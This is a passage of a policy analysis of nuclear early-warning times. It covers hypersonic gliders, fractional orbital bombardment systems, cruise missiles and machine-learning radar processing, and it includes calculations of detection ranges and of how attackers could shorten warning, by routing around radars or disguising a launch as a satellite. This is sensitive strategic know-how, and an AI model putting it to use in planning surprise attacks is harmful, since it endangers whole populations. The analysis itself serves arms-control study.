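Late radar detection is a bigger problem for the defender. A glider 50 km up stays below a ground radar's horizon far longer than a warhead hundreds of kilometres up. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) cites a RAND estimate that, for weapons with a range of 3,000 km, a ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about 6 minutes before.

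The difference is larger over intercontinental distances. Radars can detect ordinary ICBM warheads thousands of kilometres away, but Tracy and Wright, citing Acton, give a range of only a few hundred kilometres for a glider. An HTV-2-like glider nearing Washington from Russia would still be travelling at more than 4 km a second, so a radar near the target would detect it only two or three minutes before impact, at about minute 22 of a 25-minute flight. The deadline for launching the silo missiles would have passed ten minutes earlier.

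The long-range warning radars are well forward of most American targets and might detect a glider sooner if it flew near them, but an attacker could plan a route around them. To turn, a glider rolls and uses part of its lift to push sideways, which leaves less to hold it up, so it sinks into denser air and loses speed. A detour around the radars would therefore reduce the glider's range and lengthen its flight, though the glider can still make substantial turns in Tracy and Wright's model.

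The Council's briefing says that after the rocket burns out "we will lose track" of a glider, and that it evades confirmation by early-warning radars. Tracy and Wright's heat calculations contradict the first claim, at least for fast gliders and the newer satellites. The second is largely right for most of the flight, and it matters because launch on warning depends on both infrared and radar detection, a requirement called dual phenomenology. Satellites may track a glider from launch almost to impact, while radars do not detect it until it is too late to launch the silo-based missiles.

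The United States would then have to either wait for radar, which in practice means giving up launch on warning against gliders, or rely on infrared evidence alone. Tracking a hot object along a plausible path for fifteen minutes gives much better evidence than a single flash, but a fault in the satellites, their software or the data links could affect all of it at once. Faster software would help little, because radar would not yet have detected the glider.

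The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, an analysis of a partly censored Strategic Command document, describes the American warning system's sensors as "reliant first and foremost" on detection from space. That dependence is central to a Hudson Institute article first published in the Financial Times after China and Russia tested new hypersonic weapons in 2021. It argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons belong to a "system of systems" for defeating American early warning. According to the article, China and Russia could move their own satellites close to American ones and jam, deceive or destroy them, or attack data links and power supplies with cyber weapons, leaving the United States "blind" to an incoming attack.

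The article offers no calculations, and much of the threat it describes does not depend on gliders. Disabling the infrared satellites would also hide the launch of ordinary ICBMs. Radars would still detect those ICBMs at long range, about 15 minutes before impact if detection came midway through the flight, but they would detect a glider only in its last minutes. The Hudson argument is therefore sound on one point: an attacker who can disable the satellites has little left to overcome if its missiles can also avoid radar for most of their flight. Attacking the satellites would itself be alarming, and the United States would probably go on alert before any glider arrived, but its crews would still have no track to assess.

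### Not knowing where it will land

A glider can turn at any point in its glide, so computers cannot predict its landing point as they can a coasting warhead's. The Congressional Research Service rejects the claim that gliders are faster but accepts that their targets are harder to predict.

Uncertainty about where the glider will land shrinks as it slows. Tracy and Wright calculated that once it is too dim for the newer type of satellite sensor, it can travel at most 200 km to the side and 400 km forward, which limits it to an area about the size of Pennsylvania. For the older satellites, which lose it at a higher speed, the sideways limit is larger but still in the hundreds of kilometres. Ground radars should also detect the glider during its last few hundred kilometres.

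Ballistic missiles can also create some of this late uncertainty. The United States has developed and tested warheads that manoeuvre after re-entering the atmosphere, and Wright and Tracy say such a warhead could change its target by hundreds of kilometres. Unlike a glider, it could not turn much in the middle of its flight. The early uncertainty therefore comes only from gliders, and it falls in the minutes when the president would be deliberating.

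In the ordinary timeline, computers update the predicted targets at about minute 10. At that point a glider is just beginning to glide, with thousands of kilometres to go and its greatest freedom to turn. Washington and the silo fields of the northern Great Plains are more than 2,000 km apart, yet both might be within reach. An attack on the silos would put one part of the arsenal at risk, and the submarines at sea could still respond, but an attack on Washington might kill the president and cut the links needed to order any response. A president who didn't know which was the target might assume the worse case and act before the deadline.

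Software could estimate the area the glider could still reach, and update that estimate faster than a person could. But the size of that area depends on the glider's remaining speed and height, and no program could identify the target while the glider could still reach several. A better estimate might even lead a careful president to take longer to decide, because it would show how much was still unknown.

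### The gliders in service and the satellites meant to track them

Avangard, Russia's long-range glider, entered service in December 2019. According to *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* (Wright and Tracy, 2023), it is launched on SS-19 ICBMs and carries a nuclear warhead, but its capabilities are not known. It reportedly flies at Mach 20 or more, about the speed at which the HTV-2-like glider in the 2021 model begins its glide. If that is right, the model is a reasonable guide to Avangard's flight time and brightness. Avangard could turn more than the HTV-2 if it has more lift, and be somewhat dimmer if it heats up less, but it would still need a large rocket and lose speed to drag.

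China declared its DF-ZF glider, which rides on the DF-17 missile, operational in October 2019. Its reported range is 1,200 km, so from Chinese territory it can threaten Taiwan, South Korea and American bases in the region but not the United States itself. After trouble with the HTV-2 tests, the Pentagon also moved to shorter ranges in the mid-2010s, turning to non-nuclear gliders that can fly a few thousand kilometres. China's 2021 flights, one of which sent a manoeuvring vehicle around the Earth on a fractional orbit, involve a much longer route and a different warning problem.

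Tracy and Wright think Russia and China probably wanted gliders to get past American missile defences. The interceptors that protect the United States from long-range missiles cannot hit anything below about 100 km, and a glider spends most of its flight under that height. Speed was probably not the reason, since an attacker who mainly wanted to save minutes could more easily put an ordinary warhead on a depressed trajectory.

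The United States has proposed more satellites to address late radar detection. As Wright and Tracy described it in 2023, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor would put many hundreds of satellites in low orbit, backed by others higher up, to track gliders more precisely than existing satellites can. They expected it to be difficult and expensive, and doubted that defending ships against shorter-range gliders required it. Early warning of an attack on the United States is a stronger reason to build it, since low satellites could follow a glider across northern regions where existing satellites have a poor view and no radar may be in range.

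Such a network would reduce the risk of losing track of a glider and would show its turns sooner. It would not restore the second kind of evidence, because the new satellites also detect infrared radiation. Even with a complete track, the United States would have to either accept two sets of infrared satellites as independent sources or keep insisting on a radar detection that would come too late to launch the silo missiles.

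## Fractional orbital weapons and attacks disguised as satellite launches

A hypersonic glider would give American crews plenty of infrared evidence but no radar track until the last few minutes. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) would cause the same problem and arrive sooner. Unlike a glider, it enters orbit, so crews might also mistake its launch for a satellite's. In that case, they would detect the rocket within a minute but not recognize the attack until the weapon began to come down.

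Wright and Fetter calculated how much warning each case would leave. They conclude that FOBS is not a "game-changing" advance, but they think it could make a crisis more dangerous. They submitted their paper to *Science and Global Security* on 2 November 2026. The journal has not yet published it, so reviewers may still ask for changes.

### Between a ballistic missile and a bomb in orbit

In November 1967, US defense secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). He explained that an ICBM climbs to about 800 miles before falling back, while a FOBS enters an orbit only about 100 miles up (McNamara 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). Generally before the weapon has completed one orbit, a rocket engine fires to slow it down, and it falls toward its target. The engine fires about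 three minutes and 500 miles from impact, and until then the defender cannot work out where the weapon will land.

Going into orbit removes the limit on range. The northern route from the Soviet Union to the United States was roughly 10,000 km. The southern route was about 30,000 km, too far for a ballistic missile but not for a FOBS. In the 1960s American radars faced north, so a weapon coming from the south would have avoided them. A FOBS can also take the northern route, where its low path delays radar detection.

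A bomb kept in orbit would circle the Earth in peacetime and could reach the ground within minutes of a command. According to Wright and Fetter, planners in the early 1960s were interested in this idea but soon dropped it, because missiles on land and in submarines were easier to control and maintain. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Officials in Washington disagreed over whether a FOBS would break that rule. Papers from November 1967, collected in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025), include State Department guidance to its embassies. The department argued that the Soviets had not violated the treaty, because nothing suggested that the test vehicles carried nuclear weapons and a FOBS would come down before completing an orbit. E. C. Welsh, a White House space adviser, agreed that an unarmed test was legal but thought that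 a live weapon would violate the treaty. He considered an object to be in orbit once it had the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it was brought down early.

A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) is launched as part of the attack, so its exhaust plume gives the defender an early signal, provided that crews interpret it correctly. A bomb stationed in orbit may have been launched months before anyone decides to use it, in which case its launch gives no warning of when an attack will come.

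### The Soviet system and the American reply

US intelligence first detected Soviet tests of a fractional orbital bombardment system in December 1965. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, counted eleven tests by 8 August 1967. The Soviets began with three shorter flights, moved to orbital tests in September 1966 and failed several times before the last three tests apparently succeeded. Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, expected the Soviets to use the weapon mainly for a pre-emptive attack on bombers standing alert and on government command centres. He estimated that a radar would give about four minutes' warning.

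The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1968, activated the first unit in August 1969 and had 18 silos for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005). Dismantling began in 1982, and the last missile was off duty by February 1983. Wright and Fetter attribute the retirement to a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which had removed a key motive for building the weapon, and to the 1979 SALT II arms agreement, which banned fractional orbital missiles, though neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it. The magazine adds that new submarine-launched missiles gave Moscow a stealthier way to strike.

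McNamara's answer to FOBS was over-the-horizon radar, which could detect rockets soon after launch from far beyond the range of ordinary radar. He expected it to give roughly 15 minutes' warning of a FOBS attack, about as much as the northern radars gave of an ICBM attack. He thought only bombers needed that warning, because they could take off and escape. "Cities aren't going to move in the next ten minutes," he told reporters. He also said that American forces could absorb a surprise attack without any warning and still retaliate.

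Two of Walt Rostow's national security staff at the White House disagreed about the radars' reliability. Spurgeon Keeny pointed out that the radars had detected 105 of 109 launches. In real-time trials against missiles resembling a FOBS, they had detected 18 of 20 by day and 13 of 18 at night. He reported an estimate that the expanded network would give 90 percent confidence of detecting a single launch. Robert Ginsburgh replied that "high" confidence in strategic matters usually meant better than 97 percent. He put the effective warning of a FOBS attack at 11 to 16 minutes, while the alert bombers needed 15 minutes.

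The large south-facing radar at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida was designed to track satellites, and its construction began in October 1962, three years before the first Soviet test, according to the U.S. Space Force's *20th Space Surveillance Squadron*. This suggests that Wright and Fetter are wrong to describe it as a response to the Soviet programme. It began operating in 1969, after a fire destroyed the original. The radar took on warning of submarine-launched missiles in 1975 and returned to full-time space surveillance in 1987, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012). Wright and Fetter are probably right that it would detect warheads coming from the south, but its crew spends its time tracking satellites and would need some reason to treat a new object as a weapon.

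Infrared satellites did more to remove the surprise, because they detect a rocket's plume whichever way it is heading. Hughes had expected the first experimental one in mid-1970.

### What China tested in 2021

In October 2021 the Financial Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported that China had flown a weapon of this type. According to *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021), which summarised the report, a rocket carried a nuclear-capable glide vehicle through low orbit and round the globe on 27 July, and the vehicle came down within two dozen miles of its target. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, declined to comment on the report.

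The Pentagon later confirmed the main points in its annual report on China's military. It called the flight China's "first fractional orbital launch" of an ICBM with a glide vehicle, according to The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. International Business Times' *China's Exotic Orbital Weapon Covered Longest Distance With Record Flight Duration* reports that the Pentagon put the distance at about 40,000 km and the duration at more than 100 minutes.

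China's foreign ministry denied testing a weapon and said the July launch was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. The War Zone's *China’s Claim That Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Was A Spaceplane Test* questioned this because the newspaper had first dated the weapon test to August. But later accounts date it to July, and *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, also lists a second test on 13 August, so the difference in dates is weak evidence against China's account. Wright and Fetter point out that China has tested a spaceplane since September 2020 and that the same technology could be used for a spaceplane or a weapon. The Pentagon's specific description makes a weapon test more likely, but the public evidence is mainly official statements and leaks.

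Wright and Fetter note doubts about whether the vehicle was a true glider. Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, relayed a report that it had released an unidentified object in flight. *China’s New Hypersonic Capability*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, infers from the miss of two dozen miles that the system was mainly for attacking cities. A weapon that missed by that much would be useless against a command bunker, but one early test is weak evidence of a finished weapon's accuracy.

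A flight of 100 minutes takes more than three times as long as an ordinary ICBM attack. It would give the United States less warning only if crews missed or misread the launch. OTH Journal's *How China projects Hypersonic Capabilities into Space* (2023) raised the possibility of a glider waiting in orbit that could reach the ground in 15 to 20 minutes without a launch plume. The treaty forbids keeping such a weapon in orbit if it is nuclear. Gliding would also slow the descent, since an ordinary warhead can fall from a low orbit in about three minutes. Wright and Fetter see no compelling reason to launch gliders from orbit and leave them out of their calculations. They also expect warning satellites to detect the engine burn that starts a descent.

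### An attack that crews recognise

Wright and Fetter calculate that a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) would take about 18.5 minutes to travel the 7,500 km from Vypolzovo to Washington. An ICBM would take 30 minutes on its usual path and 21 on a depressed trajectory. The FOBS flies low and must reach orbital speed, 7.8 km a second, compared with 6.3 for an ICBM on its usual path. At a constant 7.8 km a second the trip would take 16 minutes, and getting up to speed and coming down account for most of the remaining time.

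A FOBS saves two and a half minutes over a depressed trajectory but carries less payload. A missile used this way can carry only 45 percent of its usual load, against 80 percent on a depressed trajectory, and part of that 45 percent is the engine that brings the weapon out of orbit.

If satellites detect the launch and crews recognise it as an attack, the first ten minutes go as they would for an ICBM. Wright and Fetter's timeline, rounded to a 20-minute flight, diverges after that:

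| Event | ICBM attack | FOBS attack |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Strategic Command finishes briefing the president | minute 10 | minute 10 |
| Radars detect the weapon and crews confirm the attack | minute 10 | minute 15 |
| Computers update the predicted target | minute 10 | minute 18 |
| Warheads detonate | minute 30 | minute 20 |

The president's time to decide falls from roughly 20 minutes to 10. On this timeline, radar confirms the attack five minutes later than it would for an ICBM, although Wright and Fetter put the delay at about ten minutes in their conclusion. Confirmed warning before impact shrinks by more, from 20 minutes to five, which is close to Hughes's 1967 estimate.

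The ten minutes include the time to send an order or move the president to safety, so decision time is shorter. If a FOBS attack threatened the missile silos, the method used above for gliders would put the deadline at about minute 7, before the briefing started. But silos are an unlikely target. McNamara judged the Soviet weapon too inaccurate to destroy them, and even with better accuracy an attacker would need far more missiles to deliver the same number of warheads.

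An attack on the president and the command links is more plausible, and the deadline for getting a launch order out would be later, just before the warheads land. If authenticating and transmitting the order takes two or three minutes, the president would have only about two or three minutes to decide after radar confirmation. He or she would have heard the satellite evidence several minutes earlier, but under current doctrine that evidence alone is not enough to launch the silo missiles.

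Wright and Fetter nevertheless think that the United States would have enough time to launch a response, so an attacker could not be confident of preventing one. Their conclusion depends partly on precautions, such as choosing responses in advance or moving leaders to safety during a crisis. Without these, a president who insists on radar evidence would probably have little time to spare.

Wright and Fetter think a country today would most likely want a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) to get past missile defences. Like a glider, a weapon in a very low orbit would fly too low for the sensors on American long-range interceptors. If a FOBS carried a third as many warheads as an ordinary missile and all of them got through, it would do better only if the defence stopped more than two thirds of the ordinary missile's warheads. Decoys may be a cheaper way to defeat the same defence.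 In their view, a FOBS that reassured its owner about retaliating could strengthen deterrence, though short-warning attacks would weaken it.

### An attack that crews take for a satellite

At McNamara's news conference, a reporter asked how the United States would know that the Soviets were not simply launching a satellite. The reporter suggested that the Soviets could let the weapon orbit once and then bring it down with three minutes' warning. McNamara replied that one weapon would be of no value to the Soviets, because there were about 40 bomber bases and they would not put enough warheads into orbit to destroy every base.

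His answer works for bombers, which were his main concern, but not for the leadership. Wright and Fetter argue that very few warheads might be enough for a decapitation strike.

Crews recognise a satellite launch partly from the rocket's plume and partly from the public notice that warns pilots about it. Wright and Fetter think there is "a good chance" crews would classify a carefully disguised weapon as a satellite and ignore it, unless they had intelligence to the contrary. Early detection, which can let a decision-maker survive other attacks, would then be useless because nobody would have alerted the president. Warning would begin only when an engine fired to bring the weapon down.

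Wright and Fetter calculate that impact comes 2.7 to 8.8 minutes after that moment, depending on the case. In their conclusion they round this to 4 to 9 minutes, leaving out the shortest result. The 2.7-minute result agrees with older estimates. McNamara gave three minutes in 1967, and a 1976 US Air Force study reached about the same figure by adding a one-minute burn to a fall of up to two minutes. The time is longer when the weapon has to steer to one side as it descends.

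All these figures are maximums. Satellites also fire engines to change their orbits, so crews might need to track the object for a while before they realized it was falling towards a city. Even in an ordinary ICBM attack, notifying the president can take until minute 9. Wright and Fetter expect that 4 to 9 minutes would probably be too short to move the president to safety, and perhaps too short to convene advisers or even tell the president about the attack.

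A weapon disguised as a satellite launch might spend 30 to 70 minutes in flight, longer than an ICBM, and in one version it would stay up for hours. The defender would lose nearly all of that time by mistaking the weapon for a satellite at launch. A system that reacted faster to the final burn could recover some of the last few minutes, but it would have to distinguish the burn from a satellite's ordinary manoeuvre on very little evidence. Correctly identifying the payload at launch would give far more warning, if anyone could do it.

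An attacker could avoid a suspicious launch on the day of the attack by putting warheads into orbit long in advance. Wright and Fetter list several drawbacks: this would violate the Outer Space Treaty, intelligence might expose it, warheads in space are hard to maintain, and only some of them would be in position at any given moment. But inspectors do not yet have a technical way to tell whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, so a violation could go unnoticed.

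### Why an attacker would hesitate

Disguising an attack as a satellite launch would be difficult. Governments usually publish a notice two or three days before a space launch, so an attacker could not fake one convincingly within hours. Wright and Fetter suggest that the United States could announce during a crisis that it would shoot down satellites launched without two days' notice. They concede that real launches are often delayed, which makes last-minute changes to a notice less suspicious.

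The weapon might also fail. A warhead coming down from orbit absorbs more heat over a longer time than one on a normal ICBM path, and an attacker might not trust a design that had never flown that way. Depressed-trajectory tests would provide some of the same experience, but neither China nor Russia is known to have made any. Russia may still have useful data from the Soviet flights of the 1960s. A country could disguise a test of the engine burn as an ordinary change of orbit, but the United States would probably detect a test that included re-entry. The absence of such tests is mildly reassuring, but a government that expected to be destroyed anyway might accept an untested weapon.

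The number of warheads would also be small, since launching several space rockets at once would raise suspicion. Most of the American arsenal would survive. The attacker would be betting that nobody was left with the authority and the means to use it, without knowing whether a presidential successor was already somewhere safe. Wright and Fetter call such an attack "extremely risky" and expect that the threat of retaliation would deter it in most cases. They take seriously the possibility that it would not deter a government that already believes an American nuclear strike is coming.

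### Old technology in a crisis

Their finding about the technology is well supported. The Soviet Union had an operational FOBS more than fifty years ago, and its rockets and engines are similar to those that launch and maneuver satellites. The Hudson Institute article discussed above criticized commentators for dismissing China's test as "nothing new". The phrase is fair as a description of the rocket, but the launch traffic that could hide one has changed since the 1960s. The United States, China and Russia together made more than twice as many launches in 2025 as in 2020.

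Ginsburgh and Keeny had a version of this argument in 1967. Keeny thought a FOBS would let the Soviets do nothing they could not already do with submarine-launched missiles or ICBMs, and he doubted that they would trust it enough to base a first strike on it. Ginsburgh accepted that an attack "out of the blue" was unattractive, but thought FOBS "could lower the threshold for a pre-emptive decision" among leaders who were already frightened. Wright and Fetter largely agree with both.

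The danger they describe comes from how the defender might react. If American leaders feared a strike with four minutes' warning, they might shorten their decision procedures in a crisis, or prepare to act on weaker evidence. An adversary who noticed would have more reason to fear an American strike, and might come to see a decapitation attack as its best hope. Software with authority to launch, which Lowther and McGiffin would let a president switch on in a crisis, is one way to shorten those procedures, so it could add to the fear that might lead an adversary to consider a disguised attack.

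Wright and Fetter calculate how much time a disguised attack would leave, but not how likely the disguise is to work or how likely anyone is to try it, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give this scenario. Their times look sound, but the launches they analyse are hypothetical, and estimating those likelihoods depends on guesses about leaders under extreme pressure. Even if the probability is low, the scenario is worth considering because the precautions against it are fairly cheap.

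One proposal is for the United States, Russia and China to ban flight tests that would demonstrate a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) and agree on strict advance notice of satellite launches during crises. These measures would make a surprise attack harder and give an early sign that a country was preparing the weapon. Threatening to shoot down unannounced satellites is more dangerous. Countries may need to replace reconnaissance satellites quickly in a crisis, and if the United States destroyed a genuine one, the other side could take it as the start of the attack it feared.

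## Cruise missiles that are slow but may be seen late

A cruise missile can shorten a defender's warning if nobody detects it, whereas a disguised orbital weapon does so because crews misread a launch they have detected. Most cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so one released 2,500 km from its target takes nearly three hours to arrive. It may still give less warning than an ICBM, which covers three times that distance in half an hour.

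### Three minutes or twenty-seven

A cruise missile has no large booster, so its launch gives infrared satellites little to detect. A bomber drops it, and one launched from a ship or submarine needs only a small rocket for a few seconds. A jet engine then carries it at low altitude, where it stays below the horizon of ground radars until it is close, as CSIS (2021) explained. Some cruise missiles also have shapes and materials that reflect very little radar energy.

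Warning time depends on how far the missile is from its target when the defender first detects it, regardless of how far it has already flown. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute. If a radar first detects it 50 km from the target, a little over three minutes remain. If the radar first detects it at 400 km, almost 27 minutes remain, about as much warning as an ordinary ICBM attack gives.

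Those two distances roughly match what a radar on the ground and a radar in an aircraft can achieve. The usual approximation for the radar horizon, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a missile 50 m above flat ground or sea, it gives these figures:

| Position of the radar | Farthest possible detection | Warning time at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
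| Antenna 20 m above the ground | about 48 km | about 3 minutes |
| Hilltop 500 m high | about 120 km | about 8 minutes |
| Aircraft at 9,000 m | about 420 km | about 28 minutes |

These are upper limits, and a small radar signature can reduce them sharply. Other things being equal, detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's reflectivity, so a missile that reflects a thousandth as much energy is detected at less than a fifth of the distance. An airborne radar that detects an ordinary missile at 400 km would detect this one at about 70 km, leaving less than five minutes of warning. Stealth matters less against a ground radar, which can't detect either missile beyond about 50 km anyway.

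Radar may also provide the only evidence of a cruise missile, because infrared satellites may never detect it. Crews could not then satisfy the rule of dual phenomenology. They would also have to tell the missile apart from ordinary air traffic. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) studied this identification problem for cruise missile defences in *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021). In a passage quoted by ExecutiveGov, it warned that any delay in positive identification would seriously weaken those defences, and that even advanced battle management systems "might be hard-pressed to respond in time". A president deciding on retaliation would need the same identification.

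### What American commanders say they cannot detect

General Gregory Guillot, who heads both NORAD and US Northern Command, told senators in February 2025 that "you can't defeat what you can't see" and that adversaries could increasingly threaten North America from beyond the range of some current sensors (Breaking Defense, 2025). Three months later, in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*, Guillot (2025) called advanced Russian and Chinese cruise missiles "difficult to detect" and noted that they can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

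He was also concerned about the aircraft and vessels that carry them. Russian heavy bombers had resumed their pre-war pace of patrols, including some along the North American coastline, and Russia had added Severodvinsk-class submarines, which carry cruise missiles, to its Pacific fleet. China had launched two submarines of a new class that could, within a few years, allow it to strike Alaska and the US West Coast covertly. In March 2026, Guillot reported long Severodvinsk deployments in both the Atlantic and the Pacific during the previous year. He expected the Chinese cruise missiles to be conventionally armed, and much of what he said about Russian ones concerned conventional strikes on infrastructure. Conventional missiles still matter for nuclear warning because crews cannot tell them from nuclear ones in flight.

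Finding the aircraft or submarine that carries a cruise missile can give far more warning than finding the missile itself. In 2025, NORAD aircraft intercepted Russian long-range aircraft 16 times inside the zones where the United States and Canada require approaching aircraft to identify themselves. According to Global News, NORAD aims to intercept bombers before they release their cruise missiles. Commanders have hours to think when fighters are escorting a bomber off Alaska, but they get no warning from an undetected submarine until radar picks up its missiles.

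Guillot mainly wants more sensors: satellites that track moving aircraft, radar planes, undersea listening systems and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce radio waves off the upper atmosphere. He was asking Congress to pay for these, and his unclassified statements include no detection distances, so outsiders cannot check the size of the gap. But the physics of the radar horizon makes his general claim credible.

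Lowther and McGiffin fear an early strike on the command system with missiles such as the Russian Kh-102. This is more plausible than a cruise missile attack on the silos, which would need hundreds of missiles to fly for hours without one being detected. According to Breaking Defense (2021), the CBO doubted that an adversary would choose cruise missiles at all when it could use cheaper alternatives such as its existing ballistic missiles. That doubt is fair if the attacker wants to cause damage, but less so if it wants surprise, since satellites detect an ICBM launch within about a minute.

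### Burevestnik

Russia's Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear power unit meant to give it almost unlimited range. President Vladimir Putin announced the project in 2018. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reported that in October 2025 Putin's chief of general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told him one had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. That is about 930 km/h, no faster than an ordinary subsonic cruise missile.

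Burevestnik would be useful to an attacker because its range gives it a wide choice of routes. It could go round the northern radars and approach the United States from the south, as a fractional orbital weapon could. Guillot listed it among several new Russian weapons that, if fielded, would "severely challenge" his ability to detect an attack, work out what it was and choose a response. The flight would take most of a day, however, which would give the defender more chances to notice the missile. Its reactor may also leave a radioactive trail, but instruments on the ground would detect this only after the missile had passed, so it would be a poor basis for warning.

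The programme's record is bad, and its present status is unclear. Russia had tested the missile at least 13 times by 2019, and US intelligence and Western analysts considered only two of those tests even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026). An explosion during testing in August 2019 killed seven people. Gerasimov declared the testing complete after the October 2025 flight, but Russia's defence ministry released no video of it. Yet in May 2026 Putin said only that work on the missile was "in the final stage", according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* from TASS, the Russian state news agency.

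Three months later, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight and record test data, were at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) took this as a possible sign of another test. No public report of a launch appears to have followed. A missile still in testing does not shorten anyone's warning today. Putin says Burevestnik can evade any missile defence, and TASS traces the project to the American withdrawal in 2001 from the treaty limiting such defences. That suggests the missile is meant for retaliation, so it does not need to arrive quickly.

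### Hypersonic cruise missiles

The six-minute flight time that Lowther and McGiffin quote is for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies above Mach 5 under engine power. Its engine is a scramjet, which burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound, so the missile does not have to carry its own oxygen. A rocket has to accelerate the missile first, because a scramjet does not work below about Mach 4.

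Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, calculated what such a missile could achieve, starting from the X-51A, an experimental American vehicle. On its last flight, in 2013, the X-51A's engine burned 120 kg of fuel in about three and a half minutes and raised its speed from Mach 4.8 to Mach 5.1. They fitted the vehicle's lift and drag to the reported flight data, then modelled a version with a more efficient engine, more fuel and a better rocket. They kept the total mass at 2,300 kg, about the most that an F-35 fighter can carry under one wing.

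Speed hardly improved. A scramjet's thrust falls as the missile goes faster, and above Mach 7 or 8 jet-type fuels release too little energy to be useful. Hydrogen would allow higher speeds, but it is bulky and hard to store. The same loss of thrust limits range. Since the engine's fuel efficiency falls in proportion to speed, speed almost drops out of the range equation, which for their vehicle comes to roughly:

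distance under power = 2,000 km × ln(1 + fuel mass ÷ empty mass)

A missile carrying fuel equal to half its empty weight would fly about 810 km under power, and one carrying fuel equal to its whole empty weight would fly about 1,400 km. Reaching 2,000 km would take more than a tonne of fuel and almost certainly a redesigned vehicle. Wright and Tracy conclude that missiles with ranges beyond 1,100 to 1,300 km would probably have to be launched from ships or the ground.

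The other hypersonic weapons in the comparison were faster. The best air-launched cruise missile modelled covers 1,030 km in 12.8 minutes, while a ballistic missile of the same total mass, with a warhead that steers after re-entry, takes about 7. Over 660 km, the cruise missile takes 6.6 minutes and a glide vehicle 5.1. The model uses public data about American technology, so a Russian or Chinese design could do somewhat better, but the fuel limits the speed of any missile that burns something like jet fuel.

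Six minutes is therefore a realistic flight time over about 600 km, but a ballistic missile fired from the same place would arrive sooner. Lowther and McGiffin described missiles of this kind as still in development, but Russia has since fielded one, Zircon. Ships and submarines can launch it, and it reportedly flies about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6, which takes about four minutes. It would probably be easier to detect than a slow missile. The X-51A flew about 20 km up, and a ground radar's horizon for a target at that height is about 600 km away, so a coastal radar might detect a Zircon soon after launch. That would give about four minutes of warning, slightly more than for a subsonic missile first detected at 50 km.

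### Pulling a track out of the clutter

Faster assessment would not help against a missile that no sensor has detected. If the missile appears on a radar three minutes before impact, the president has at most three minutes, even if software assesses the threat in a second. More warning has to come from new sensors, or from echoes that existing radars receive but their operators never see.

A radar picks up returns from the ground, weather and birds, known as clutter, and filters most of them out so that they do not confuse the operator. This filtering can also remove a faint missile track. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, said that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across the far north of North America, had gone unanalysed, according to Defense Daily. To address this, NORAD has a program called Pathfinder, which uses machine learning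 to look for objects in raw data from military, civilian and commercial sensors.

In 2015 a protester flew a gyrocopter, a very light aircraft, to the US Capitol, and the sensors in use that day failed to identify it. Pathfinder detected the gyrocopter when NORAD ran the software on the recorded data, according to The Watch, a journal published by Northern Command. In another demonstration, Pathfinder used the civil aviation authority's radars to detect small drones that the existing system had never been able to detect alone, according to Global News. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones in discarded radar data.

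The tests show that old radars collect more data than their operators see. They are weaker evidence about cruise missiles, because the targets were light aircraft and drones. The people who reran the 2015 data also already knew that it included a gyrocopter, which a crew on watch would not have known. The accounts come from the military commands that built or use the software, and they do not include detection distances or false alarm rates.

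How much warning time software could add depends on the radar. At 900 km/h, every 15 km of earlier detection adds a minute. If a ground radar's operators now recognise a missile at 35 km and its horizon is at 50 km, better processing can add at most one minute. With an airborne radar, detecting a stealthy missile at 200 km instead of 70 km would add almost nine minutes. The largest gain would come from recognising a faint track in the far north, because a missile that crossed the radar line 3,000 km short of its target would have more than three hours left to fly. At a height of 50 m, though, it could also pass between two widely spaced radars and leave no echo for software to find.

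Unlike the automated response that Lowther and McGiffin propose, this use of AI would give people more warning time. But radar designers discard clutter because nearly all of it is harmless, and software that keeps more of it will sometimes register a flock of birds as a track. A fighter can go and check a faint track three hours before impact, but in the last three minutes the crew would have to decide without that check whether to believe a track that the old system would have discarded.

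## Whether warning times were already this short in the Cold War

For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had only minutes to judge a possible attack, and critics of the argument for AI rely on this precedent. Testing it requires separating flight time from warning time, because new sensors sometimes gave leaders more warning of the same missiles.

### From hours to half an hour

In the 1950s the main threat to the United States came from bombers, which needed hours to arrive. Hays traces the first American warning networks partly to President Eisenhower's fear of a "nuclear Pearl Harbor". One network, the Distant Early Warning Line, was a chain of radars across the far north. Around 1960 the National Security Council's planning board expected the line to give "adequate time" to make decisions and get bombers into the air, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which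 publishes declassified documents.

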